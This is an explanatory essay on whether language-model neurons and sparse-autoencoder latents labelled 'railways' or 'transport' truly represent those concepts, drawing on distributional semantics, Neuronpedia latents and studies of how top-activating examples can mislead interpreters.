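# Does a neuron that responds to railway text stand for transport systems?

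## What would it mean for a neuron to stand for transport?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its makers choose the training text and procedure, but not what the numbers inside the network come to represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by studying those numbers and how they produce the output. One of the field's older practices is to give a single element of a network a short label based on the text it responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers who inspected neurons by hand in 2015 and 2016 found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Other elements respond strongly to passages about railways and tramways, and a natural label for one of those is "transport systems". That label can mean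 several quite different things, and some of them may be true of an element while others are false.

In an invented example, a researcher runs a model over a large body of text, records how strongly one neuron responds at every point, and sorts the results from highest to lowest. The top three passages are "The tramway opened in 1863 with a gauge of 1,435 millimetres" (9.2), "Trains for the coast leave from platform 4" (8.8), and "The company laid a second track to the harbour and ordered twelve trams" (8.5). A soup recipe scores 0. The researcher reads twenty of the neuron's strongest passages. "Railways" would describe most of them, but trams don't quite fit, and the eleventh passage is about a city operator that runs trams and buses. The researcher therefore chooses a broader label, "transport systems", to cover the whole list.

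Researchers have often labelled neurons in much this way. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes a 2017 study by Kádár and colleagues, who took the 20 five-word snippets with the highest values for each neuron and worked out by hand what the snippets shared. This procedure doesn't determine how general the label should be.

### The parts, and how to interfere with them

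A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "tram" might be one token and "tramway" two. Most current models are transformers, which hold a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module first adds information from other tokens to the vector, and then a feed-forward block (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) adds what it computes from that token's vector alone. In a model that predicts the next token, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "rail" can reflect the words before it but not those after.

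A neuron is one element of the MLP block. It multiplies the token's vector h by a set of input weights w, adds a constant b, and puts the sum through a function σ, which in the original transformer turns negative numbers into zero:

a = σ(w · h + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that token, and the neuron fires when a is high. It then adds a · u to the token's vector, where u is its set of output weights. The input weights and what earlier layers have put into h determine when the neuron fires, while the output weights determine how its firing affects the rest of the computation, including which next tokens it makes more likely (its promoted tokens). A list of the passages that activate a neuron most strongly is therefore evidence only about when it fires. In the older literature, Sajjad and colleagues use "neuron" more loosely, for any single dimension of any component's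 output.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A neuron might respond to both tramways and knitting patterns, for example. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. Partly because neurons are polysemantic, much recent work studies latents instead. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few elements from a very large set. Each element is a latent, which many papers call a feature, and is not part of the model. Barez and colleagues report that many latents come much closer than neurons to responding to a single subject, but warn that many may be illusory or have no causal role. The question about railways is the same for neurons and latents, and "unit"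 can mean either.

Researchers commonly interfere with a unit in three ways. Ablation sets it to zero, or to its average value, while the model runs. A researcher could ablate the railway unit while the model continues "The tram pulled up at the" and check whether "stop" becomes less likely. An interchange intervention gives the unit the value it had on another input. A researcher could run the model on a sentence about a tram driver and on one about a baker, copy the unit's value from the first run into the second, and see whether the model now continues the baker's sentence as if he worked on the trams. Steering raises or lowers the unit's value while the model writes, and the researcher could check, for example, whether the text turns only to railways or also to ferries and airports.

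### Four readings of the same list

Each passage on the invented list contains a word like "tram" or "train" and many other words common in railway histories. Each is also about railways, and about transport. A unit that responded to any one of these properties could produce the same list.

On the word-form reading, the neuron detects particular strings, such as "rail" and "tram", whatever they mean in their sentence. On the neighbour reading, it detects words and phrases that tend to occur near those strings, such as "platform", "gauge" and "opened in 1863". On the rail reading, it stands for rail transport, however the text expresses it. On the transport reading, which matches the neuron's label, it stands for transport in general, including buses, ferries and airlines.

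A unit produces a number for every token, so a single sentence can distinguish the four. Here is an invented example: "Gripping the rail, the poet stepped down from the platform, took a taxi across town and just caught the 8.15 to Leeds."

The word-form reading predicts that the unit fires only on "rail", even though the word here means a handrail. The neighbour reading predicts that it fires on "platform", even though the word here means a stage, and quite possibly on "8.15", because railway text often contains clock times. The rail reading predicts that it does not fire on "rail", "platform" or "taxi", but does fire by the end of "caught the 8.15 to Leeds", where no single token is a railway word. The transport reading predicts that it fires by the end of that phrase and also on "taxi".

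The sentence is contrived, the 8.15 could be a coach, and a single sentence would be weak evidence anyway. A real unit might also give 9 on "tram", 4 on "bus" and 1 on "ship" (invented numbers again), which none of the readings describes well. The last two readings also require deciding what counts, for instance whether a cable car is rail or a pipeline is transport. But the four readings imply different responses from the unit, so we can choose between them by experiment.

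### Is it all co-occurrence anyway?

A sceptic might say that we can accept the neighbour reading without running a test, because a language model learns from text. Whatever it learns about trams comes from which tokens occur together, so on this view the name "transport unit" overstates what can only be a co-occurrence unit.

The premise is close enough to true, but the conclusion does not follow, because "co-occurrence" covers two things that linguists separated long before language models existed. The distributional hypothesis is the idea that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. Lenci and Sahlgren, in *Distributional Semantics*, trace it largely to the American linguist Zellig Harris, who held that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". His example was that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" have almost the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer"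 share only some.

In *The distributional hypothesis*, Sahlgren (2008) distinguishes two kinds of distributional relation between words. Words are syntagmatically related when they appear together in a text, as "wolf" and "hungry" do in "the wolf is hungry". They are paradigmatically related when they appear with the same neighbours and could replace each other, as "hungry" and "thirsty" could in that sentence. "Tram" and "stop" are mainly syntagmatically related. "Tram" and "bus" are paradigmatically related because both appear after verbs such as "wait for", "miss" and "take".

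The two relations can give a word very different neighbours, even in the same text. Sahlgren took ten million words of English at high-school level and looked up the nearest neighbours of "knife" in two models built only from word counts. The syntagmatic model counted which words occurred together in stretches of about 150 words. Its neighbours for "knife" were "cut", "blade", "spoon", "cutterhead", "noni" and "nimuk", the last two being a boy and his dog in a story where a knife matters to the plot. The paradigmatic model compared only the two words on either side, and gave "hammer", "hat", "shovel", "pencil", "spoon" and, for no obvious reason, "blanker". Only "spoon" is on both lists, and Sahlgren's earlier experiments also found very little overlap between the two types of model. The first list contains things that turn up around knives, while the second contains mostly objects that a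 person might pick up instead of a knife, though "hat" fits that description loosely.

The neighbour reading concerns words that appear together, such as "tram" and "stop", whereas the rail and transport readings need the model to treat "tram" and "train", or "tram" and "bus", as alike. Text also contains evidence that words are alike, even when they never appear together. Lemaire and Denhière (2008), in *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarity*, searched 24 million words of the newspaper *Le Monde* from 1999 and found "internet" 131 times and "web" 94 times, but never found the two together.

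Their own simulation gives the sceptic some support, though. They fed children's texts paragraph by paragraph to Latent Semantic Analysis, a method that builds word vectors from the paragraphs in which words occur, and tracked what raised or lowered the similarity of 28 word pairs. For the French words for "buy" and "shop", similarity rose by 0.58 overall. Paragraphs that contained both words raised it by 0.73, paragraphs that contained only one lowered it by 0.29, and indirect links through other words the pair had in common raised it by just 0.14. But "buy" and "shop" are a pair like "tram" and "stop", and Sahlgren uses Latent Semantic Analysis as his example of a model that profiles words by the regions of text they occur in, so it ought to give this result.

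The type of context a method uses makes a difference. *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings* (2016) compared word vectors learned from different contexts. Vectors from wide windows of surrounding words best matched human judgements of whether two words share a topic. Vectors from grammatical contexts (such as which word is the object of which verb) did best on whether two words have a similar function.

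Wang (2026) shows in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that next-token prediction picks up similarity of context in the vectors that a model stores for its tokens. The model's probability for token v in context X is proportional to exp(E_v · Θ(X)), where E_v is the token's vector and Θ(X) is the vector that the model computes from the context. If "tram" and "bus" had identical vectors, the model would give them the same probability in every context, and if its predictions were accurate, the two words would be equally common in each context. Wang proves a version of this for vectors that are merely close. The distance between two token vectors sets an upper and a lower limit on how far the words' contexts differ, as measured by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the two distributions of contexts are the same. The distance between the vectors does not measure whether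 "tram" and "bus" ever share a sentence.

The limits include an error term, √(ε/p), where ε is the model's prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer word, so the guarantee is weaker for "funicular" than for "bus". Wang also ran a small simulation with words from 16 groups, training the model only to predict the next token, without giving it the groups. Even so, across the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between their vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the dissimilarity of their contexts.

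In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) derive nested categories from shared contexts, which is even closer to the relation between rail and transport. They start with a table that has a row for every word and a column for every context, and records whether the word ever follows that context. They centre the table and use singular value decomposition to split it into components, ordered by importance. According to their analysis, a model's word vectors come to line up with these components during training, the most important first. In a toy data set of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ...", the first component separates plants from animals and the second separates mammals from other animals. A particular sign on one component identifies animals, a combination of signs on two identifies mammals, and a combination on three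 identifies felines. Transport, rail and tram could nest in the same way if their contexts do.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), a related analysis, reports that a model's representations of two contexts grow more alike during training when similar sets of words can follow them, however frequent each word is. "She waited for the" and "He just missed the" might be such a pair, since "tram", "bus" or "train" can follow either.

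A model can also learn to group words that share no neighbours. *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019) describes artificial data in which certain words had only their neighbours' neighbours in common. Skip-gram, a well-known method for learning word vectors by prediction, still placed those words together, while a simpler measure that weighs direct neighbours did not.

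*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) also provides some evidence, from the course of training. It used child-directed speech in which some tokens stand for things in the surroundings and others for spoken words, and tested how much a thing-token helps a model predict the matching word. In transformers, counts of how often the two occur together explained this benefit early in training, but explained later improvements less well. In LSTMs, an older type of network, the benefit continued to follow the counts and improved little. The experiment concerns links between words and things rather than categories like transport, but it is evidence against the idea that a transformer can only learn which tokens occur together.

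These results show that text contains enough for a model to learn that trams are like buses, but not that a single neuron carries that knowledge. Most of them concern word vectors, and several come from toy data or from idealised models in which the vectors can take any value. The animal example gives a reason to doubt that one neuron does, because "mammal" was a combination of two components and neither stood for it alone. Shared contexts also don't settle where the category ends. Sahlgren concedes that distributional similarity groups together synonyms, opposites, and general terms with their specific cases, so "tram" can be close to "train", "bus" and "vehicle" alike, with nothing to separate rail from other transport.

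He also writes that distributional models capture the meanings that are in the text, as opposed to those in people's heads or out in the world. This is a useful answer to the objection that a program which has only read about trams cannot have a concept of them. We can test the four readings as claims about meanings in text, without first deciding whether the model understands anything.

### Firing, wording and use

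A person who says that a unit stands for transport is usually making three claims. The first is that the unit fires on texts about transport and not on other texts. The second is that it fires whatever the wording, on "caught the 8.15 to Leeds" as well as on "took the train". The third is that the model uses the unit, so that changing its value changes what the model writes about transport. One might call all three concept-level attribution, though that phrase can also mean tracing a concept back to the training texts behind it, as *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) does.

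Researchers can easily test one of these claims and announce another. Barez and colleagues describe a neuron whose activation is high whenever the token is the word "blue" and near zero otherwise. If manipulating the neuron also shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts, they say we can conclude that it corresponds to the concept of blue. This standard tests both when the neuron fires and how it affects the output, which is stricter than listing the passages that activate it most strongly. But it doesn't require the neuron to respond when the same concept is worded differently. A neuron that fires on the word "blue" but not on "the colour of a clear sky" would pass, and so would a railway neuron that fires only on the string "tram".

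A neuron might respond to every form of transport in every phrasing while later layers make no use of it. This difference between firing and use is better known. Sajjad and colleagues point out that finding a concept in a neuron does not by itself show that the neuron matters to the model's performance. To test this, they use ablation and look for a large drop in performance or a changed prediction.

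The opposite case, in which the model uses a neuron that does not stand for transport, is just as possible and probably easier to mistake for success. Suppose ablating the invented neuron makes "stop" much less likely after "The tram pulled up at the". The model clearly uses the neuron, but the result would be the same if the neuron only linked the string "tram" to the string "stop" and carried no information about buses. Researchers who claim that the model uses the neuron therefore have to specify what it uses the neuron for, and their evidence has to include sentences that are about transport but lack the word "tram", or the reverse.

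## What do the railway and transport units found so far respond to?

Researchers have found many units that respond to rail or transport text. Nearly all are latents, and the evidence for most of them is little more than a label and a list of promoted tokens. An early exception, from the work by Kádár that Sajjad and colleagues use as an example of labelling by hand, is a unit in a recurrent network. This older kind of language model reads a text word by word and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each word to the next.

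Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, trained a network on photograph captions from the MS COCO dataset. One part learned to predict the next word of a caption, and another learned to predict the visual features of the photograph. They then listed the snippets from other captions that activated each hidden unit most strongly. For one unit in the next-word part, the strongest three-word snippets include "other cars driving", "engine car traveling", "watches cars racing" and "with passengers driving". They describe its pattern as a word for a vehicle followed by a verb of transport. Activation is measured at the last word of each snippet, so the unit is highly active at "driving" when it comes right after "cars".

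None of the four readings quite fits this, because the pattern is partly grammatical. That makes sense for a network that predicts the next word, since a caption will probably continue "cars driving" with "down" or "on". Other units in the same part of the network respond to similar templates, such as "a dog pokes his head" and "white cat sticking his head".

The evidence is thin, though. Kádár and colleagues judged the unit by reading its four snippets. One has no vehicle in it, and all four end in a verb of motion, so a unit that responded to "driving", "traveling" and "racing" after any word could have produced the same list. Captions with "cars parked" and "dogs racing" would help show whether the unit responds to vehicles or to verbs of motion. None of the snippets includes a train either, unless "engine car" is part of one.

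*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) describes a neuron that scores "race" as the next word, and both horse-racing and motorbike-racing words activate it. But this neuron is at the network's output, where each neuron is assigned a word in advance, so it doesn't show that the network formed a concept of racing by itself.

### A latent that fires on "rail"

Much of the evidence about rail comes from Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent in many dictionaries. A dictionary is the full set of latents in one sparse autoencoder. A page can show how often the latent fires, passages it fires on, its promoted tokens, and its label, which is usually written by another language model.

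Latent 5314 belongs to a dictionary for layer 5 of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has two labels, "terms related to railways" and "terms related to rail transportation". The first 23 passages on its page fit these labels well, so a researcher who read only twenty would have no reason to doubt them. The passages describe soldiers loading vehicles at a railhead, someone finding a discount rail pass, and a freight boom moving oil.

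The 24th passage is about a "Rail Kit" for a portable gas grill. Further down, the latent fires on several other things that have nothing to do with trains:

| Where the latent fires | Activation |
|---|---|
| "the rail head officer" | 49.46 |
| "Rail Kit", for a gas grill | 42.60 |
| "(railways)", where "rail" is a separate token | 39.36 |
| "unibody rail", part of a car | 37.55 |
| "guardrail" | 25.51 |
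| "off the rails", about a computer program | 22.59 |
| "railing against", meaning complaining | 12.53 |
| "BART", the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system | 12.39 |
| "railways", as a single token | 9.05 |
| "railway", as a single token | 6.15 |

A sentence about how reliable the railways have been activates the latent less than a quarter as much as a grill part does, although on the rail reading it should activate it much more. The word "railways" gives an activation of 39.36 when the model receives "rail" as a separate token, and 9.05 when the whole word is one token. The meaning is the same in both cases, so the latent seems to respond to the token "rail". This is a very strict version of the word-form reading, in which even a longer form of the same word gets only a weak response.

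The promoted tokens fit this too. The top three are "roads", "ways" and "road", which turn "rail" into "railroads", "railways" and "railroad". The latent apparently detects the first piece of a word and helps the model finish it. It may also have a weak link to the subject, since a few other promoted tokens, such as "locom" and "Transit", can't complete the word, and "BART" doesn't contain "rail". I think this is weak evidence, because the latent also activates at 6.12 on the first piece of "Rousseff", the surname of a Brazilian president, about the same as on "railway".

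The result means that the label on 5314 is too broad. GPT-2 small may still represent more about railways at this layer, since the same dictionary has separate Neuronpedia entries for railroads and public transport.

### Other rail and transport latents

The next table compares eight latents, including 5314. The models other than GPT-2 small are from Google's Gemma family. The last column is a judgement based on each latent's label and promoted tokens and, for 5314, also on the passages above. No test has established the interpretation of any of these latents.

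| Neuronpedia entry | Model and layer | Machine-written label | Share of tokens on which it fires | Some promoted tokens | Reading it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-res-jb/8204 | GPT-2 small, 0 | "phrases related to railways" | 0.013% | railway, railroad, Rail | Word form |
| 2-res_slefr-ajt/5456 | GPT-2 small, 2 | "references to trams or tram-related topics" | 0.003% | tram, pling, pler | Word form |
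| 2-res-jb/9939 | GPT-2 small, 2 | "words related to transportation infrastructure, specifically rail and subway lines" | 0.163% | trains, buses, commuters, streetcar | Neighbour, or public transport |
| 5-res-jb/5314 | GPT-2 small, 5 | "terms related to railways" | 0.011% | roads, ways, cars | Word form |
| 8-res_post_32k-oai/5956 | GPT-2 small, 8 | "transportation infrastructure, specifically railways and telecommunications" | 0.162% | Tycoon, operator, Company, cables, Railway | Neighbour, or large industries |
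| 12-res-matryoshka-dc/8433 | Gemma 2 2B, 12 | "terminology related to railway infrastructure and operations" | 0.020% | locomotives, ferrovi, Trains | Rail |
| 34-gemmascope-res-131k/118239 | Gemma 2 27B, 34 | "Japanese railway stations"; also "standalone numbers and numeric tokens" | 0.035% | JR, ANA, train | Neighbour |
| 14-gemmascope-2-transcoder-262k/99424 | Gemma 3 27B, 14 | "railway transport and systems" | 0.001% | rumen, link, Surf, market | None |

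For latent 8204, we can rule out three of the four readings without running anything. Its dictionary works on the vectors at the start of GPT-2 small, before the first attention module adds information from other tokens. At that point, the vector for "rail" is the same in a sentence about a handrail as in one about a train, apart from its position in the text, so no latent there can respond to what a sentence is about. A latent can still group word forms whose stored vectors are similar, as 8204 seems to do with "railway" and "railroad".

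Other latents at layer 0 show how coarse this grouping is. One on Neuronpedia promotes "train", "Amtrak" (the American passenger railway), "training" and "trained". A neighbouring entry is labelled "keywords related to rail transportation and infrastructure", but its promoted tokens include "railing". The word "transportation" has its own entry.

The tram latent, 5456, comes two layers later. It promotes "tram" most strongly, but "pling" and "pler" are close behind, and "pling" completes "trampling" after the token "tram". If the latent stood for trams, it would probably promote "stop", "line" or "bus" more strongly than "pling". It probably responds to the letters "tram" wherever they form a token, though the promoted tokens alone can't prove this. An easy test would be to see whether it activates on a sentence about a crowd trampling a fence.

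Latent 9939 is broader. Its label mentions rail and subway lines, but the tokens it promotes include "buses" and "commuters", which go beyond rail. This suggests a concept of public transport, but we would also expect it on the neighbour reading, because text that mentions a subway line often mentions buses a few words later. Testing whether the latent fires on a sentence about buses in a town without trains would be more informative. A similar public transport latent on Neuronpedia promotes "planners" as well as "buses" and "streetcar". Planners are not a form of transport, but articles about transport often mention them.

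Latent 8433 is the best candidate in the table for one that represents railways specifically. It promotes "locomotives" and also "ferrovi", which begins words for "railway" in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, so its effect doesn't depend on English spelling. It also makes "airport", "runway" and the French "aéroport" less likely, which a latent for transport in general would be unlikely to do. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a similar latent with a wider label on Neuronpedia, "information related to transportation and railway systems". That latent promotes "station", "train", "conductor" and the Japanese character for a station, and makes "flights" and "wings" less likely, which supports the "railway systems" part of the label much better than the "transportation" part.

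Both latents could still depend on railway words in the input. A latent that fired only on the words for "railway" in several languages might promote the same tokens. Properly supporting the interpretation that they represent rail would require showing that each one fires by the end of "caught the 8.15 to Leeds", which implies a train without using a railway word.

The two labels of latent 118239, one about Japanese railway stations and the other about numbers, may both be partly right, although they seem to contradict each other. Articles about Japanese stations are full of distances, station codes and opening years, and a latent could fire only on the numbers in such articles. The token it promotes most strongly is "JR", the usual abbreviation for Japan Railways. A latent like this would be a clear case for the neighbour reading. It would still carry more information about the subject than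 a latent for numbers does, because it would have to use the context to pick out the right numbers.

The label for latent 5956 covers both railways and telecommunications, and its promoted tokens include "monop", "operator", "Corporation" and "cables". It may respond to large regulated industries, including railways. But it also promotes "Tycoon" and "Retirement", which follow "Railroad" in the names of a computer game, Railroad Tycoon, and an American pension agency, the Railroad Retirement Board. So it could instead be predicting words that come after "Railroad". Either explanation would make "transportation infrastructure" a poor label.

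Latent 99424 has the label closest to the one in the invented example, but none of its promoted tokens support that label. They include "rumen" (or the start of a longer word), "link", "node" and "market". The latent comes from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to use an MLP block's input to predict what the block adds to a token's vector. The label may be wrong, or it may correctly describe when the latent fires. A latent at layer 14 of a large model can also affect the output through later layers, and a list of directly promoted tokens leaves out those effects. Neuronpedia has a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B, a latent whose label is about transportation methods but which promotes only fragments such as "ital" and "ingu".

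### Are there latents for transport in general?

Some latents cover much more than rail. Neuronpedia has one labelled "methods of transportation" that promotes "ferry", "taxis", "subway", "flights" and "buses". Judged by promoted tokens alone, it fits the transport reading much better than any latent in the table. However, it fires on 1.139% of tokens, roughly a hundred times as often as latent 5314. That seems high for ordinary text, even though transport is a common subject. The latent may also fire on deliveries and journeys, since "courier" is among its promoted tokens.

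Another broad latent promotes "canoe", "pilgrimage", "trek" and "caravan", according to Neuronpedia. These words relate more to travel than to transport systems, since a pilgrimage can be entirely on foot. A third, in Llama 3.1 8B, promotes "transportation" and "transport" but also "mode" and "modes", as Neuronpedia shows. It may represent the phrase "modes of transportation", which a person could use without having any particular vehicle in mind.

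The labels are not reliable enough to settle how broad a range of text these latents respond to. Language models wrote the labels, and people may not have checked them. Neuronpedia lists three increasingly broad labels for the same latent in Gemma 2 2B: "train", "train and train track", and "references to trains and railway-related terminology". Another latent on Neuronpedia is labelled "keywords related to trains and transportation infrastructure", although the ten tokens it promotes most are all forms of the word "train".

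### The transit latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic go further with a transport latent than any of these entries do. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's 2024 models. The smallest autoencoder has roughly one million latents, one of which is labelled "Transit infrastructure". This latent fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes.

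To check whether the latent fires on the right texts, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the text fitted the label for about 1,000 of the latent's activations. It rated all the texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the label. Fixing the latent at five times its highest observed value also changed what the model wrote, making it mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

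The latent also fires on relevant images, although the sparse autoencoder was trained only on text. This is strong evidence against the idea that the latent responds only to particular words, since a picture of a train normally doesn't contain the word "train".

Templeton and colleagues found that text that makes the transit latent fire strongly tends to be about transit, but they did not measure how often text about transit makes the latent fire. They explain that it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and that a latent may stand for something narrower than its label. They tested a latent about the Golden Gate Bridge on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but they report no similar check for transit.

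A narrower label seems quite possible. The paper prints five of the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and all five involve a crossing. In the first, the train lines all have to use one bridge. The others mention an underwater tunnel, the approaches to bridges and tunnels, an aqueduct, and the Transbay Tube, which carries trains under San Francisco Bay. The label "ways across or through an obstacle" would explain these passages at least as well as "transit" does. It would explain the wormholes better, and perhaps also the weak activations on mechanical instructions about which "through-holes" to use for particular parts.

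The steering experiment does not show whether the unit responds to transit infrastructure or to crossings, because a bridge is both. Comparing its responses to two invented sentences might help. "The tram ran along a flat street" has transit without much of an obstacle, while "The climbers squeezed through a gap in the rock" has an obstacle and no transit system. The paper does not report such a comparison, and with only five passages, the narrower label is no more than a suspicion.

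### Neurons rather than latents

A transport latent doesn't imply that the model has a transport neuron. Templeton and colleagues correlated a random sample of their latents with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When they inspected best matches by hand, they found almost no resemblance between what the neuron and the latent responded to. They also inspected 50 random neurons, which were typically polysemantic.

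Some researchers think the field gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared neurons with latents as a way of finding the parts of a model that handle subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys". In Gemma 2 models, the neurons did about as well as the latents. It also reports small sets of neurons that carry out a step such as going from a city to its state. Because these are sets, the result is compatible with a model that uses thirty neurons for railways but has no single neuron that stands for them.

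Any railway neuron in GPT-2 or any railway MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already has a public, machine-written description. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* came with GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

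Each neuron in Llama also needs two descriptions. It multiplies two weighted sums, applying a function to one of them first, so its activation can be well below zero as well as above it. Choi and colleagues describe the two directions separately. One of their neurons has its lowest activations on passages about places such as Puget Sound, on America's west coast, and high activations on phrases such as "the east coast". A neuron could likewise be strongly positive on trains and strongly negative on aeroplanes, and a list of the passages with its highest activations would show only the trains.

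No published study appears to have taken a transport neuron from either collection and tested it for firing, wording and use.

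## Why can a neuron's strongest passages and its label mislead?

The public neuron descriptions from OpenAI and from Choi and colleagues rest on the same kind of evidence as the invented label "transport systems", except that a language model reads the strongest passages and writes the label. The corpus, the text from which the passages are drawn, may lack passages that would have suggested a different label. The label may also fit the strongest passages but poorly describe what the neuron does on all other text.

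### The corpus limits what a search can find

Suppose a neuron fires as strongly on ski lifts as on trams, and a researcher searches the back issues of a railway magazine for the passages that activate it most. The list will be full of trams. Reading more of the list won't reveal the response to ski lifts, because the magazine hardly ever mentions them.

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze tried to avoid this problem by composing inputs instead of searching for them. Researchers who study image networks already did this by calculating how a small change to each pixel would affect a neuron, making the changes that raise its activation, and repeating. This is harder with words, because you can't change "tram" slightly towards "bus" and still have a word. Poerner and colleagues therefore let each position in a five-word input hold a mixture of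 words, such as 60% "tram" and 40% "bus", which can change in small steps. As the process goes on, they force each mixture towards a single word.

They used 566,435 photograph captions to train a network of the kind Kádár and colleagues had studied, then applied the method to it. For 160 randomly chosen output neurons, the composed inputs produced higher activations on average than the best snippets from the captions.

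The snippet that most strongly activated the output neuron for "race" was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45, so a researcher with only the captions would probably have called it a horse-racing neuron. The composed input "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" reached 13.32 (the misspelling comes from the network's dictionary), although nothing in the captions had suggested a link to motorcycles.

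It's less clear what the right label would be. Poerner and colleagues interpret the result as one neuron responding to different concepts. Sajjad and colleagues, who describe the result in their survey, conclude instead that the horse-racing neuron was a general "racing" neuron, responding to one broader concept that includes both.

We can't tell from the composed input which of these accounts is right. It puts horses and motorcycles in the same string, so the total of 13.32 doesn't separate out the motorcycles' contribution. It also contains no runners, yachts or racing cars, which should activate a general racing neuron. Since the network's design ties this neuron to the word "race", horses and motorcycles could each raise its activation separately, without the network grouping them as kinds of racing. Likewise, if the composed input for a railway neuron mixed trams with ferries, it would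 show that "railways" was too narrow a label, but not that "transport" was right.

A corpus can also make a neuron look more sensitive to grammar than it is. Captions are mostly grammatical, so a neuron's strongest caption will usually be grammatical too. For one neuron in the visual half of the network, the best snippet was "fighter jet flying in formation" (31.25), but the ungrammatical composed input "propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight" activated it more strongly (37.82). Poerner and colleagues found that composed inputs for this half rarely contained words like "in" or "the", although the captions had made such words seem important.

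However, "phrases" has no obvious connection with aircraft and is hard to interpret. Sajjad and colleagues warn that composed inputs are often nonsensical and difficult to analyse on their own. These inputs are more useful for suggesting that a label has missed something than for finding a better label.

### When a different corpus suggests a different concept

The racing neuron's label was at least on the right subject. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes a worse problem in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A neuron's activations could appear to encode a single, simple concept when they encoded something far more complex. As *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarises the finding, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron seemed to share a concept within any one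 dataset, but the concepts from different datasets were entirely unrelated. For example, a neuron might seem to respond to railways in encyclopaedia articles and to cookery in novels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the fact that common corpora contain only narrow slices of possible English sentences. Houses in a city may illustrate how the two could combine. The twenty northernmost houses may all be bungalows because a bungalow estate happens to lie on the northern edge, while in the next city they may all be farmhouses. Each list looks coherent, but "north" doesn't mean "bungalow" or "farmhouse".

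A neuron's activation depends on how far a token's vector lies in one particular direction. Some passage in the corpus must activate the neuron most. If BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, the next strongest passages will often resemble that one, and the list of top passages will seem to have a subject even if the direction has little to do with that subject.

Studying latents instead of neurons does not necessarily solve this problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues report the same effect for linear combinations of activations, which are weighted sums of many neurons' values. A sparse autoencoder also computes each latent from a weighted sum, but its weights are trained so that few latents are active at once, which may help.

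One precaution is to search several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because its passages come from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of strongest passages draws on at least two of them. It also studies only neurons that promote a particular next token, which it expects to behave more consistently than others. But it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text. For a railway neuron, one could count how many of its twenty strongest passages come from the same source. If all twenty are encyclopaedia articles about tramways, they don't show what the neuron does in novels, timetables or computer code.

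### The passages below the top

Even in a varied corpus, the strongest passages may be unusual examples of what a neuron responds to. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked at weaker responses too. They use "neuron" to mean one number in the vector that a layer passes on, not an element of an MLP block. They ran Llama-3.2-3B on news stories from four categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech) and plotted each neuron's values separately for each category. Each category's values usually formed a rough bell curve. For the neurons most closely tied to a category, the curves of different categories had different centres and overlapped little.

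They then read stories from the bottom, middle and top of these curves for two neurons. Neuron 1525 is associated mainly with Sci/Tech stories. The stories near the middle are about microprocessors and other chips, as one would expect. Stories near the top cover a company's flat-rate prices for Wi-Fi hotspots and a Japanese phone operator that buys handsets from Motorola. Stories near the bottom include one about a genetic change that produced marathon runners. A researcher who read only the top stories might well have labelled the neuron "telecoms companies" without seeing the ones about microprocessors.

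Neuron 2587, which is associated mainly with Business, shows a similar shift. Stories in the middle of its activation range cover a bank's purchase and a drinks company's earnings, while those near the top are about database software and chip designers.

This is only suggestive, since Haider and colleagues print three shortened stories for each point on the curve, and the four categories are very broad. But a railway neuron could easily behave the same way. Its strongest passages might be about the finances of tram companies, with ordinary train journeys in the middle of its activation range.

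They also tested whether treating part of a neuron's range separately makes a practical difference. In GPT-2, they selected half the neurons in a late layer as the most relevant to a news category and set them to zero. The model's accuracy fell by 87 percentage points on that category and by about 16 on the others. Then they set each of these neurons to zero only when its value was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that category. Accuracy fell by 85 points on the category but by only 6 on the others.

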